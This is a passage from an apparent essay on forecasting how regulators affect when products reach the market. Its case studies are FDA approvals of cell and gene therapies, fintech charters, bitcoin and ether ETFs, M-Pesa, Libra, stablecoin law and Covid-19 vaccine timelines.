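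The group has published several versions. *Estimating the Clinical Pipeline of Cell and Gene Therapies* (Quinn, Young and colleagues) contains the 2019 projection. *Durable cell and gene therapy potential patient and financial impact* (Young, Quinn and Trusheim, 2021) counted uses rather than products. NEWDIGS's *Cell and Gene therapy (CGT) pipeline deep dive* updated the figures with data to December 2023.

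| Projection | Approvals | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn and colleagues, 2019 | 30 to 60 products by 2030 | About 350,000 in total by 2030 |
| Young and colleagues, 2021 | 63.5 uses through 2030 (54 to 74) | 93,000 in 2030 alone |
| NEWDIGS, data to 2023 | 85 uses by 2033 (75 to 96), with four to eight new approvals a year | More than 105,000 a year eligible by 2032 |

The projections of approvals have held up fairly well. Norman's *Clinical development success rates for durable cell and gene therapies* reports that the number of approved durable therapies rose from zero in 2017 to 30 by 2025, so it reached the bottom of the 2019 range five years early. If the 85 uses expected by 2033 include the 34 that already had approval, the update implies about five new ones a year and about 70 by the end of 2030, which is within the 2021 range. NEWDIGS nevertheless concedes in *Cell and gene therapy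 (CGT) products and pipeline* that approvals have been "slower than originally anticipated", though this is truer of the FDA's forecast than of the group's own.

### Where products dropped out

Pfizer lost three gene therapies in nine months, none of them because the FDA refused approval. In June 2024 its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, failed its final trial. In December, without having applied for approval, Pfizer gave up the rights to a haemophilia A therapy that had succeeded in its final trial five months earlier. In February 2025 it stopped selling Beqvez, its haemophilia B therapy, ten months after the FDA approved it.

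Failed trials remove the most products. In the later NEWDIGS data, 68% to 75% of durable therapies that entered the last phase succeeded. The overall success rate for rare diseases is 19%, so most of the losses come before that phase.

Some therapies that work well enough never reach the FDA because their business prospects are poor. Companies shelved three sickle cell programmes in 2023, probably because they expected Casgevy and Lyfgenia to arrive first. The NEWDIGS researchers suspect that many early cancellations were made for similar reasons, but their data don't distinguish commercial cancellations from medical failures.

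The regulator can also be the reason a company does not apply. In November 2025 the Dutch-American company uniQure said the FDA no longer accepted a comparison with outside patient records as the main evidence for its Huntington's disease therapy. Pinchbeck (2026), in *Industry Insights*, describes the dispute that followed. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* later reported that uniQure would file after all, following major shifts at the agency. A count made during the dispute would have included this therapy among the products that never reached the regulator, without showing that the regulator was part of the reason.

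The NEWDIGS researchers found that every durable therapy submitted to the FDA had eventually won approval. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the FDA rejected none of them, but that is wrong if a rejection includes a complete response letter, the FDA's formal refusal to approve an application as it stands. Several products in the table of approvals first received one.

| Product | First refusal | Main objection | Approval | Months between |
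|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roctavian | August 2020 | Too little follow-up of patients | June 2023 | 34 |
| Ryoncil | October 2020 | Need for another trial | December 2024 | 50 |
| Zevaskyn | April 2024 | Manufacturing | April 2025 | 12 |
| Kresladi | June 2024 | Manufacturing | March 2026 | 21 |
| Fayuvi | July 2025 | Manufacturing | September 2026 | 14 |
| Tudriqev | July 2025 | Trial design | Summer 2026 | 10 to 13 |

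Half of these refusals were over manufacturing. Makers grow gene therapies in living cells, where a small change in the process can change the product, so the FDA examines the factory and its records along with the trial results. Kansteiner (2026), in *Ultragenyx, after FDA speed bump, lands 1st gene therapy nod*, reports that Fayuvi's maker, Ultragenyx, won approval for a different gene therapy, Genglycos, a little over a year after the company's manufacturing setback.

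Kresladi is the clearest case of a working product that had to wait for FDA approval. It treats a rare immune disorder that kills many children in their first years, and all nine children in its trial survived. The FDA asked for more manufacturing information, and approval took another 21 months. Outsiders don't know what the agency found, so they can't tell how much of that time a careful company would have needed anyway.

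A few products have gone longer without approval. In 2023 BrainStorm withdrew its application for a cell therapy for the nerve disease ALS after the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 1 that the evidence was insufficient. The FDA refused tabelecleucel, an immune-cell treatment for a cancer that can follow transplants, in January 2025 over a contractor's factory and again in January 2026 over its trial, and it was not on the August 2026 list. In July 2025 the agency refused deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency later postponed its next decision on deramiocel from 22 August to 22 November 2026 because the company had added data, according to the *Industry Insights* column in *Cell & Gene Therapy Insights*.

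### If the FDA had refused nothing

These dates allow a test of the claim that the agency is the bottleneck. If the FDA had approved every product named here on the day the agency first refused it, the count for 2024 would rise from nine to ten, because Ryoncil would move back to 2020 while Zevaskyn and Kresladi would move into 2024. The count for 2025 would rise from five to eight, because it would lose Zevaskyn but gain Fayuvi, Tudriqev, tabelecleucel and deramiocel.

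Approvals in 2025 were five short of the bottom of the FDA's range and ten short of its middle. Refusals thus account for three of the missing approvals. They had much less effect on the total since 2019, which would have been 40 rather than 38 without them, because most refusals delayed approvals instead of preventing them.

The FDA has also delayed products without rejecting them. It missed its November 2020 target date for Breyanzi because pandemic travel limits kept inspectors from a factory in Texas, and approved the product 81 days later. In 2023 it told the maker of Amtagvi that it lacked the staff to finish on time, and approved the product 83 days after the original date. Hiring reviewers can prevent delays like Amtagvi's, but both delays were short compared with a median development time of nearly seven years. The FDA aims to decide on urgent applications within eight months of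 receipt, about a tenth of that time.

The main objection to this test is that the FDA also decides what the trials must show. A product that fails in phase 3 might have reached patients under a looser standard, and companies rarely apply when the agency has told them to expect a refusal. Evidence from other countries weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Elsallab and colleagues found that only 44 of the 995 products had been approved in at least one of the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, though some of the rest were still in trials. If an unusually strict FDA were the main obstacle, many more therapies should have been approved elsewhere. But the five regulators ask for similar evidence, so approvals would also be rare if all five set the standard too high.

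### When the FDA went faster than its reviewers advised

Marks, who co-wrote the 2019 forecast, twice overruled his own staff to approve a gene therapy. In June 2023 he approved Elevidys, Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne, for boys aged four and five, although reviewers doubted that its effect on a muscle protein would help them. The main trial missed its goal that October. In June 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers and extended the approval to almost all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

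Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving Elevidys. According to CGTLive's *Regulatory tracker*, the FDA removed patients who cannot walk from the approval on 14 November 2025 and added its most prominent safety warning. The wider approval had lasted 17 months. A forecaster who assumed the FDA would be cautious would have predicted that approval too late, and one who assumed it was permanent would have overestimated how many patients would receive the drug.

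Marks left the agency in spring 2025. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had long criticised approvals that rested on thin evidence, but the FDA also moved to loosen some requirements. In mid-2025 it lifted special safety restrictions on six CAR-T therapies, which made it easier for hospitals to offer them. In the autumn it proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for therapies made for one or a few patients. These therapies could be approved on data from very few patients if they corrected a known genetic cause. Hoffman (2025), in *Top FDA Gene and Cell Therapy News*, described the agency as increasingly flexible on rare diseases and manufacturing that year.

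By contrast, in early 2026 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the industry's trade association, complained in its *Q1 2026 Sector Snapshot* (2026) of "a string of surprising complete response letters" and of delayed reviews. The FDA approved one product, Kresladi, in the first quarter. Prasad's departure, which the agency announced for April, lifted the share prices of gene therapy companies, and the FDA approved five more products between 23 April and 17 September. The change of leader may have affected some of those decisions but cannot explain all of them, because the companies had finished their trials well before he left.

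Policy statements would have been a poor guide to either half of the year. Based on the counts since 2021, a forecast for 2027 would be about six approvals. The larger group of products that entered trials around 2020 is now due, so a median of seven is reasonable, with an 80% range of four to eleven. The range needs to be wide because the FDA changed its demands twice in 18 months.

### From approval to patients

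Approvals came fairly close to the NEWDIGS projections, but the number of patients treated did not. In January 2024 Marks and another FDA official wrote that American hospitals had given more than 27,000 doses of the six approved CAR-T products since 2017. Other durable therapies had reached far fewer people. To reach the projected 350,000 patients by the end of 2030, hospitals would have to treat about 46,000 a year from 2024 on, roughly eleven times the earlier yearly average for CAR-T. CAR-T use was growing, so the gap is smaller when measured against the latest year, but the projection still looks several times too high.

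A more optimistic forecast, *Estimating the Financial Impact of Gene Therapy in the U.S*, used 109 late-stage trials to project 1.09 million patients between 2020 and 2034, or about 73,000 a year, under assumptions it calls conservative. In its update, NEWDIGS describes its 105,000 patients a year as treatable and warns that fewer will receive treatment.

Several approved products have had hardly any patients. Glybera, the first gene therapy approved in Europe, cost about a million euros, and only one patient received it commercially between its approval in 2012 and its withdrawal in 2017. Nobody received Beqvez, a haemophilia treatment, commercially before Pfizer dropped it, citing weak demand from patients and doctors who already had other treatments. It was still on the FDA's list in August 2026, because the list records licences rather than sales. Bluebird bio won European approval for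 Zynteglo, its treatment for an inherited anaemia, in 2019, three years before US approval. Patients in Europe did not get it any sooner, because the company failed to agree on a price with Germany and withdrew from Europe in 2021.

Even a strong product can spread slowly after approval. By the end of September 2025, nearly two years after Casgevy was first approved, 39 patients worldwide had received it outside trials. Doctors have to collect a patient's blood-forming cells, sometimes more than once, send them to a factory for editing, and give the patient chemotherapy before returning them. Treatment can require weeks in hospital and carry a risk of infertility.

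Money adds to the delay. An insurer pays millions of dollars at once for benefits that last decades, though the patient may later move to another insurer, and hospitals can lose money on each treatment (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026). Government also matters as a payer, because Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covers many Americans with sickle cell disease. By July 2025, 33 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico had joined a federal scheme that ties the price of gene therapies to their results. Together they covered about 84% of Medicaid patients with the disease. A forecaster estimating Casgevy's use in 2030 would learn more from how many of those patients start treatment each quarter than from the FDA's next approvals.

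## Look for other legal routes to market: fintech

A company that lends, moves or invests money often has several legal ways to reach the same customer, because the law treats banks, lenders, payment services and investment funds differently. A gene therapy, by contrast, can reach American patients only through the FDA. If one regulator refuses or stalls, the financial company may be able to offer much the same service under another licence or through a partner that already has one. Drone companies similarly flew under waivers while they waited for a general rule.

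To find these routes, a forecaster lists every legal way a customer could get the service. The list might include the licence the firm wants, a narrower licence, a partner's licence, a similar product that the regulator already allows, and a legal opinion that the service needs no licence. For each route, the forecaster notes what it costs and which customers it leaves out. They then list who could overrule the regulator and when each could next act. This is usually a court, the legislature, or a new government that replaces the agency's head.

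### The fintech charter that nobody received

Financial technology firms, or fintechs, sell financial services mainly through software. In the United States, a fintech that lends nationwide has to deal with each state's licences and interest-rate limits, while a national bank answers mainly to one federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 31 July 2018, the OCC announced that it would accept applications for national bank charters from fintechs that take no deposits (OCC, 2018).

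Its officials expected to issue one soon. Joseph Otting, who headed the agency, told reporters that the first application should arrive by early 2019, according to American Banker's *Fintechs interested in OCC charter despite lawsuits*. His deputy Stephen Lybarger thought it might come in January and that the charter could take effect as soon as 18 months later, Finadium reported. Manatt's *Otting Paints Positive Picture for Fintech Charters* reports that Otting then predicted the OCC would issue its first charter in the first quarter of 2019. The two forecasts are consistent only if Otting meant a preliminary approval, because on Lybarger's estimate a firm that applied in January 2019 would open in mid-2020 at the earliest.

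The OCC had still issued no charter under the policy in June 2021 (Bloomberg Tax's *National Charter for Fintech Lenders Revived by Second Circuit* (2021)), so Otting's forecast was at least 26 months too early. New York's financial regulator had sued, and in 2019 a district court set the policy aside for every fintech that takes no deposits, including those with no link to New York (Orrick's *2nd Circuit says challenge to OCC’s fintech charter is unripe* (2021)). An appeals court reversed that on 3 June 2021, but only because New York had not yet suffered any harm. The dispute would not be ready for a court until the OCC received an application from, or chartered, a firm that New York would otherwise regulate (Justia's *Lacewell v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2021)).

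The courts would not rule on whether the charter was legal until a firm applied for one, and firms did not want to apply until the courts had ruled. Jones Day (2021) warned applicants that any charter would probably bring another lawsuit from the states. Manatt had expected many firms to let someone else apply first.

In 2020, the company Figure tried a variation, applying for a national bank charter without federal deposit insurance. State regulators sued over that too, but dropped the case in January 2022 after Figure agreed to seek insurance, according to the OCC (2022). Figure later withdrew its application, Banking Dive reported. In an essay on the withdrawal, its chief executive, Cagney (2023), accused regulators and banks of stalling new technology, but said the company would continue as an independent fintech.

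### Lending through partner banks

Figure could carry on because lending did not require the charter. The OCC's 2018 announcement listed state bank charters, business licences and partnerships with existing banks as alternatives.

*FinTech-Issued Personal Loans in the U.S.* (Flagg and Hannon, 2023) describes how fintechs lend through partnerships with banks. Under a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, a national bank may charge borrowers in other states the interest rate its home state allows. The fintech finds the borrower, and a bank in a state with high interest-rate limits or none makes the loan. The bank keeps the loan for days or months, then sells it to the fintech, which usually sells it to investors. Two small banks, WebBank and Cross River, were the partners in 95% of the partnership offers that lenders posted to consumers.

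The partnerships grew before the OCC opened its charter and kept growing without it. Personal lending by the fintechs that GAO interviewed rose from $2.5 billion in 2013 to $17.7 billion in 2017. By the end of 2022, fintechs' unsecured personal loans totaled about $50 billion, or 35% of all unsecured personal loan balances. In the first quarter of 2026, fintechs made 45% of new unsecured personal loans, measured by number of loans rather than dollars, according to TransUnion's *Q2 2026 Highlights* (2026).

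Flagg and Hannon also provide a better test than fintechs' growth. If state limits were holding fintechs back, they should have a smaller share of lending in states with low limits. Flagg and Hannon found similar amounts of fintech lending whatever the limit, so the lack of a charter did little to keep fintechs from lending to customers.

Operating without a bank charter may still have cost the lenders money. PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Automakers Pursue Bank Charters to Expand Lending* describes how several went to some trouble to become banks by other means. Varo won a full national charter in 2020, Square opened a Utah industrial bank in 2021, and LendingClub and SoFi each bought a small bank. In April 2026 the credit card company Mission Lane applied for a charter to make loans itself instead of relying on two partner banks (National Mortgage News' *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank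 charters in 2026* (2026)).

An alternative route has its own legal risks, and a forecaster should ask who could close it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *Madden v. Midland Funding* that loans above the legal rate in New York and Connecticut lost their protection from state interest rate limits once a bank sold them to a nonbank. The ruling restricted lending through bank partnerships in both states, and a wider one could have damaged the whole business.

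### Bitcoin funds and the court

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is an investment fund whose shares people can buy on a stock exchange through an ordinary brokerage account. A spot bitcoin ETF holds bitcoin itself, while a bitcoin futures ETF holds contracts on bitcoin's future price. An exchange needs permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list either kind.

Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the cryptocurrency company Gemini, first applied for a spot fund in 2013. The SEC has to rule on each application by a legal deadline, which it generally meets, unlike the FAA with its drone rules. Forecasters therefore knew the decision date and had to predict only the outcome. The Winklevoss deadline was 11 March 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that people were calling the decision a coin toss, but other estimates were lower. A prediction market on approval traded between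 24% and 37%, according to CCN, and in CoinDesk's *Are Bitcoin Traders Planning for an ETF Approval?* an analyst at the investment bank Needham gave less than a 25% chance of approval in 2017. The SEC refused the application on 10 March.

The commission kept refusing, turning down more than 20 filings from 2018 to March 2023, according to its chair, Gensler, in *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products*. The law firm Steptoe counts 16. In 2023 two Bloomberg analysts, Eric Balchunas and James Seyffart, changed their published odds of approval several times.

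| Date in 2023 | Odds | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | About 1% | The SEC had refused every application |
| July | 50% | BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had applied |
| Early August | 65% by the end of 2023 | A court was about to rule on one refusal |
| End of August | 75% by the end of 2023, 95% by the end of 2024 | The SEC had lost |
| October | 90% for a launch by 10 January 2024 | The SEC had not appealed |

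The SEC approved eleven funds on 10 January 2024, and trading began the next day. The analysts had forecast a launch rather than an approval, so the 75% forecast missed by eleven days and the 90% forecast by one. Both were still good forecasts, unlike the 1% forecast.

Grayscale brought the court case. It ran a $12.4 billion trust that held 3.4% of all bitcoin (Davis Polk's *D.C. Circuit victory for $12.4 billion Grayscale bitcoin investment fund*), and it wanted to turn the trust into a listed fund. The SEC had let bitcoin futures funds trade since October 2021, and Grayscale argued that a spot fund was too similar for the SEC to refuse. On 29 August 2023 three appeals judges unanimously agreed. The SEC's approval of futures funds had in effect undermined its refusals of spot funds. The judges had heard the arguments in March, and their sceptical questions to the SEC's lawyer were public,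 so by spring a forecaster who had listed the bodies that could overrule the SEC had good reason to forecast a probability well above 1%.

The ruling did not order the SEC to approve anything. Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) points out that the court left in place the market manipulation test behind the refusals, so the commission could have tried to refuse again with better reasons. It chose not to, and Gensler said that circumstances had changed. Steptoe believes the approvals would not have happened without the ruling.

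Balchunas explained that the 65% already took account of a Grayscale win, and that the ruling was more decisive than the pair had expected (ForkLog's *Bloomberg analysts raise odds of a spot Bitcoin ETF this year* (2023)). A forecaster can account for a possible ruling explicitly. Suppose Grayscale had an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of approval that year was 75% after a win and 25% after a loss. The forecast before the ruling is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. Other assumptions would give the same total, but a forecaster who writes down the ones they used knows in advance how far to move the forecast when the ruling comes.

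Before 2024, investors could already buy bitcoin directly, through futures funds, or through Grayscale's trust. The trust was a poor substitute because it sold new shares only to wealthy and institutional investors, and its shares, according to Mondaq, typically traded well below the value of the bitcoin behind them. The SEC's approval of spot bitcoin funds therefore mattered a good deal for convenience and cost. The new funds traded $4.6 billion on their first day, according to MFDF's *SEC Approves Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* (2024), though part of that was Grayscale's existing investors selling. By the end of 2024 the funds held roughly $100 billion, after the price of bitcoin had doubled that year.

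### Ether funds: from 25% to 75% in a day

Companies began applying to offer spot funds for ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, in September 2023. The SEC had to rule on the first application by 23 May 2024. In January, Balchunas put the chance of approval by May at about 70%. By March he had cut it to 30% (The Block's *Bloomberg analysts substantially lower likelihood of spot Ethereum ETF approval in May* (2024)), and it later fell to 25%. On 20 May he and Seyffart raised it to 75% after hearing talk that the SEC was reversing itself. The SEC approved the funds three days later.

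The price of ether rose nearly 16% after the analysts' post, The Block reported, so traders had been just as unprepared. The companies had been unprepared too, and Fortune (2024) described applicants scrambling to get ready.

The most common explanation was political. A week earlier, the Senate had voted to overturn SEC guidance that discouraged banks from holding customers' cryptocurrency, and The Block's *Do potential spot Ethereum ETF approvals signal a shift* (2024) suggested that the vote might explain the change. An election was six months away, and Donald Trump was courting cryptocurrency owners. But there was also a legal explanation that relied only on public information. The SEC had let ether futures funds trade since October 2023, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Approves Exchange Listings for Spot Ether ETPs* (2024). Grayscale's argument therefore applied to ether almost unchanged,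 and the SEC would have risked losing the same case again if it had refused. That was as true in March as in January, when the odds were 70%. The analysts seem to have given more weight to how little the SEC was engaging with applicants, which is weaker evidence than its recent loss in court, though one event can't show that 25% was unreasonable.

A forecast of the launch would also have had to allow time for the SEC to declare the funds' registration documents effective, which it did on 22 July. Trading began the next day, 61 days after the widely reported approval (Troutman Pepper's *SEC Approves Spot Ether ETFs* (2024)). First-day trading was a little over $1 billion, less than a quarter of the bitcoin figure.

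### M-Pesa: a service that needed no banking licence

M-Pesa, which lets Kenyans send money by mobile phone and turn it into cash at local shops, launched without a banking licence or a new law. Its operator, Safaricom, approached the central bank in August 2006, according to a case study by AFI, a network of central banks and financial regulators. In January 2007 a legal opinion concluded that the service was not banking, since Safaricom would keep customers' money in trust at a commercial bank and would not lend it out. The central bank sent a "letter of no objection" in February, and M-Pesa opened in March, seven months after the first approach. A forecaster in 2006 might have assumed that a phone company would need a banking licence, or that Kenya would first have to write a law.

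Safaricom's mobile money service, M-PESA, registered more than 20,000 customers in its first month, well ahead of the business plan (Hughes and Lonie, 2007, *M-PESA*). It had 175,000 by June 2007 and 5.4 million by January 2009. By March 2014, 12.5 million customers in Kenya had used mobile money services within the past 30 days (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014, *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya*). Kenya's detailed regulations for mobile money took effect only in August 2014, so a forecaster who assumed that deployment had to wait for them would have been more than seven years late.

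Business Daily recounts that, despite the letter, the banks complained that M-Pesa was a financial product that would take their deposits, and that the finance minister, John Michuki, ordered an audit. M-Pesa passed. By then, closing it would have angered millions of customers, and the banks' lobbying could hardly outweigh that. A product that launches quickly under a light permission can become harder to stop every month.

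M-Pesa had demand in Kenya as well as permission, because most Kenyans had no bank account and many sent money to relatives in distant villages. In South Africa, where far more people had bank accounts, it attracted few users, and Vodacom closed it there in 2016.

### Libra: stopped without a formal refusal

On 18 June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that a group of companies would run and back with cash and government debt. The Libra Association's *Introducing Libra* set a goal of launching in the first half of 2020. *Facebook Takes the Wraps Off Its Secretive Libra Project* (Marinova, 2019) reported that executives suggested Libra would arrive first on Messenger and WhatsApp.

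Libra never launched, so a forecaster should score its slip as "never" rather than as a length of time. No regulator formally refused it. Within weeks of the announcement, members of Congress asked Facebook to stop work, and France's finance minister later said that Europe could not allow it. Two senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning them of closer scrutiny if they took part, and all three left the group in October 2019. The project shrank its plans, took the name Diem in December 2020 and then arranged for Silvergate, a California bank, to issue the coin. Federal officials did not agree to that either. Diem sold its assets to Silvergate in January 2022, 19 months after the end of its launch window.

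The partner-bank route had worked for online lenders because regulators did not strongly object to them. It failed for Libra because officials objected to a company with billions of users issuing money, and they could put pressure on any partner it found. Changing the licence does not remove an objection to the firm itself or to its size.

Meanwhile, smaller firms were selling very similar stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Circle issued USDC under state licences, and Tether sold its coin from abroad. In October 2021 Facebook tested a digital wallet with another company's stablecoin. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2019 that regulators would stop Facebook would have been badly wrong to conclude that they would stop digital dollars too.

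### The stablecoin law of 2025

Stablecoins were already in wide use when Congress created a federal licence for the firms that issue them. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025, eight months after the 2024 election. The law gave regulators a year to write their rules. The OCC issued its main rule in October 2026, three months late, and left the requirements on money laundering and sanctions for a separate rule. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the main rule covers non-bank issuers and takes effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the law.

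Before the law passed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent endorsed a forecast of $2 trillion in stablecoins by the end of 2028. Supply rose to a little over $300 billion by the end of 2025, then fell. It was $289 billion on 12 November 2026, close to its level in September 2025 (EconoTimes, *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days*, 2026), and $284 billion by 27 November (EconoTimes, *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion*, 2026). To reach $2 trillion on time, supply would now have to multiply by about 2.5 each year.

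Most of the law isn't in force, so it would be unfair to say it has failed. But a forecaster who assumed its passage had removed the last obstacle would have greatly overestimated stablecoin supply for 2026. Supply tends to fall when cryptocurrency markets do, because traders use stablecoins to buy and sell other cryptocurrencies. CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) shows bitcoin near $60,000, less than half its 2025 peak. Demand, rather than legal permission, seems to have determined stablecoin supply this year.

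### Why a smooth approval curve misleads

The SEC refused more than 20 bitcoin funds, then approved eleven on the same day in January 2024. It had made one decision and repeated it, so the refusals were a smaller reference class than they appeared. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which after 20 refusals and no approvals gives the next application a 1-in-22 chance, or 4.5%. If the eleven applications had been independent, each with that chance, the probability of at least one approval would have been 40%, and the probability of eleven approvals would have been practically zero. A forecaster should count such refusals as one policy and ask what could change it.

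The change is also likely to come on or soon after a particular date. Suppose a maritime agency refuses every pilotless ferry, and a court will rule at the end of 2029 on whether that is legal. The ferry company has an even chance of winning. Before the ruling, or after a defeat, the chance of approval is 2% a year. After a win, the chance of approval in 2030 is 80%. The second column below shows the chance that the company has its permit by the end of each year. The third shows a smooth forecast, which assumes the same chance of approval every year and reaches the same figure for 2030.

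| By the end of | With the court date | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 17% |
| 2029 | 4% | 32% |
| 2030 | 43% | 43% |

The smooth forecast is far too optimistic about 2028 and 2029. It is also of little use once the court has ruled, because the chance for 2030 is then either 80% or 2%. A company that hired its crew because of the 32% chance by 2029 would have paid them to wait for a ruling, while one that ignored the ruling because approval looked unlikely could be caught unprepared, as the ether applicants were.

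A court ruling doesn't always produce a jump in deployment. When the OCC won its appeal in June 2021, fintechs did not rush to apply for its charter. The court had dismissed New York's case without deciding whether the charter was lawful, whereas the judges in Grayscale's case rejected the SEC's reason for turning it down. Grayscale and its rivals also had funds ready to list, while fintech lenders already had partner banks by 2021. A forecaster should therefore check what the court would decide and whether anyone is ready to act on the ruling.

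Elections work more slowly, through the people a new government appoints. Simpson Thacher's *OCC Signals Heightened Focus on De Novo Charter Application Quality* (2026) says that after Trump took office in January 2025, the OCC approved new bank charters "at a pace not seen in recent history". PYMNTS's *The New FinTech Scorecard Starts With a Bank Charter* (2026) reports that digital-asset firms filed 14 charter applications in 2025 and about six more early in 2026. The banking statutes had barely changed. In mid-2024, a forecaster could have made one estimate for each likely winner and weighted them by the polls, but a count of charters from the previous four years would not have predicted the increase. New appointments can slow approvals again after the next election, so a forecast that runs past January 2029 also needs two estimates.

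## Allow for a fast regulator: Covid-19 vaccines and medical AI

A change of government can speed up an agency, as it did for American bank charters in 2025, and an emergency can speed one up much more. On 11 December 2020, the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in the United States, from Pfizer and BioNTech, three weeks after the companies applied (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). In April 2020, *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* (Thompson, 2020) had said in the New York Times that FDA approvals typically take a full year and cannot be skipped.

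To allow for a fast regulator, a forecaster first lists what could speed up approval. An emergency may open a quicker legal route, or regulators abroad may act first. The agency may have told firms in advance what evidence it will accept, or the product may closely resemble one already on sale. The forecaster estimates how many months each would save, and from which step. They then assume approval arrives tomorrow and list what would still limit use, such as the number of units, the staff to operate them, and who will pay.

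Suppose a storm destroys the only bridge to an island, and the maritime agency issues a permit for pilotless ferries in three weeks instead of four years. The faster permit doesn't help a company whose boat still can't moor. A company with a finished boat can launch that month, but it may carry only 300 people a day, while the bridge carried 10,000.

### What forecasters expected in 2020

In early April 2020, *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine* (Jacobson, 2020) reported that vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years to develop but that experts thought 12 to 18 months plausible. An expert quoted in *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (Akpan, 2020) said that even 18 months would be "absolutely unprecedented".

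That summer, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, asked 28 vaccine specialists, most of them working in Canada and with a median of 25 years' experience, for their best, soonest and latest dates for three milestones. Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) gives the dates. McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, interviewed 16 experts and asked them in early September whether they wanted to update their answers. They fed the estimates into a simulation of the vaccines in development and published the results in October.

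Forecasters without special expertise also made predictions. Bloomberg Businessweek published estimates from Good Judgment, which pays a network of people with good forecasting records. Metaculus users answered three relevant questions: *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*, *Will a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine candidate that has demonstrated an efficacy rate >75%* (2020) and *When will an efficacious COVID-19 vaccine obtain emergency use authorization* (2020).

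| Forecast made | Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2020 | Good Judgment | US doses for 25 million people | 9% by end of March 2021, 34% by end of September | About the start of February 2021 |
| June to July 2020 | 28 experts | Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | March 2021 (December 2020 to July 2021) | November 2020 |
| June to July 2020 | 28 experts | Vaccine for people at highest risk | March or April 2021 (February to December 2021) | December 2020 |
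| June to July 2020 | 28 experts | Vaccine for the general public | September or October 2021 (June 2021 to July 2022) | Spring 2021 |
| October 2020 | 16 experts and a simulation | Full or conditional approval by a strict regulator | Under 2% in 2020, 50% by end of April 2021 | December 2020 |
| 2020 | 138 Metaculus users | 10 million people vaccinated | 8 September 2021 (6 March 2021 to 5 June 2022) | 30 January 2021 |
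| Late October 2020 | 136 Metaculus users | 10 million people vaccinated by 1 March 2021 | 27% | Yes |
| Late November 2020 | 45 Metaculus users | US emergency authorisation | 16 December (12 to 21 December) | 11 December |

The experts' ranges run from their median soonest date to their median latest date. They are not 80% ranges, because the experts attached no probabilities to those dates. The Metaculus ranges cover only the middle half of the probability. Even so, all three milestones the experts forecast arrived before the median soonest date. These early arrivals are closer to one surprise than three, because an early trial result brings everything after it forward.

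McDonnell and colleagues' forecast can be compared with events because it counted conditional approvals, although it excluded emergency authorisations, the route the FDA used. The European Union granted the same vaccine a conditional approval on 21 December 2020, so an outcome to which their model gave less than one chance in fifty happened within about ten weeks. Full American approval came in August 2021, well inside their range.

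The public predicted the vaccine timeline about as well as the specialists did. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) asked 1,015 Americans and 1,049 Canadians the same questions. Their median dates for general availability were August and September 2021, respectively. Kane and colleagues concluded that both the public and the specialists were too pessimistic, and that the officials' date of early 2021, which the press had repeated, was closer. Doctors were even more pessimistic. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey from 2020, 23.2% expected no useful vaccine.

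A few people did better. A forecaster writing in UnHerd recalled telling friends in May that regulators would probably authorise a vaccine by the end of the year. In August, the same forecaster gave reasons to expect doses for 25 million Americans around February 2021. One success among so many forecasters could be luck, but it suggests that the information needed for a better forecast was available.

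### Trial time and review time

The 28 specialists mainly misjudged the timing of the trials, not the speed of the regulator. They expected people at highest risk to get a vaccine within about a month of the first large trial's results, which already assumed a very fast review. But their forecast for the trial was about four months too late, which made their forecasts for later milestones too late as well.

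McDonnell and colleagues' interviews support the same conclusion. Their experts thought the final trial would most likely take nine months and the review three. Pfizer's final trial took less than four months, from late July until the company applied on 20 November, and the review took three weeks. The trial was about five months shorter than the experts estimated, and the review a little over two months shorter.

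However, the regulator was responsible for part of the trial time. The FDA required companies to follow participants for a median of two months to check for late side effects. Roll Call's *FDA authorizes first COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reports that this angered the White House because it pushed the trial results past the November election. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for authorization eleven days later, once it had the safety data. The rule therefore probably delayed the application by weeks rather than months.

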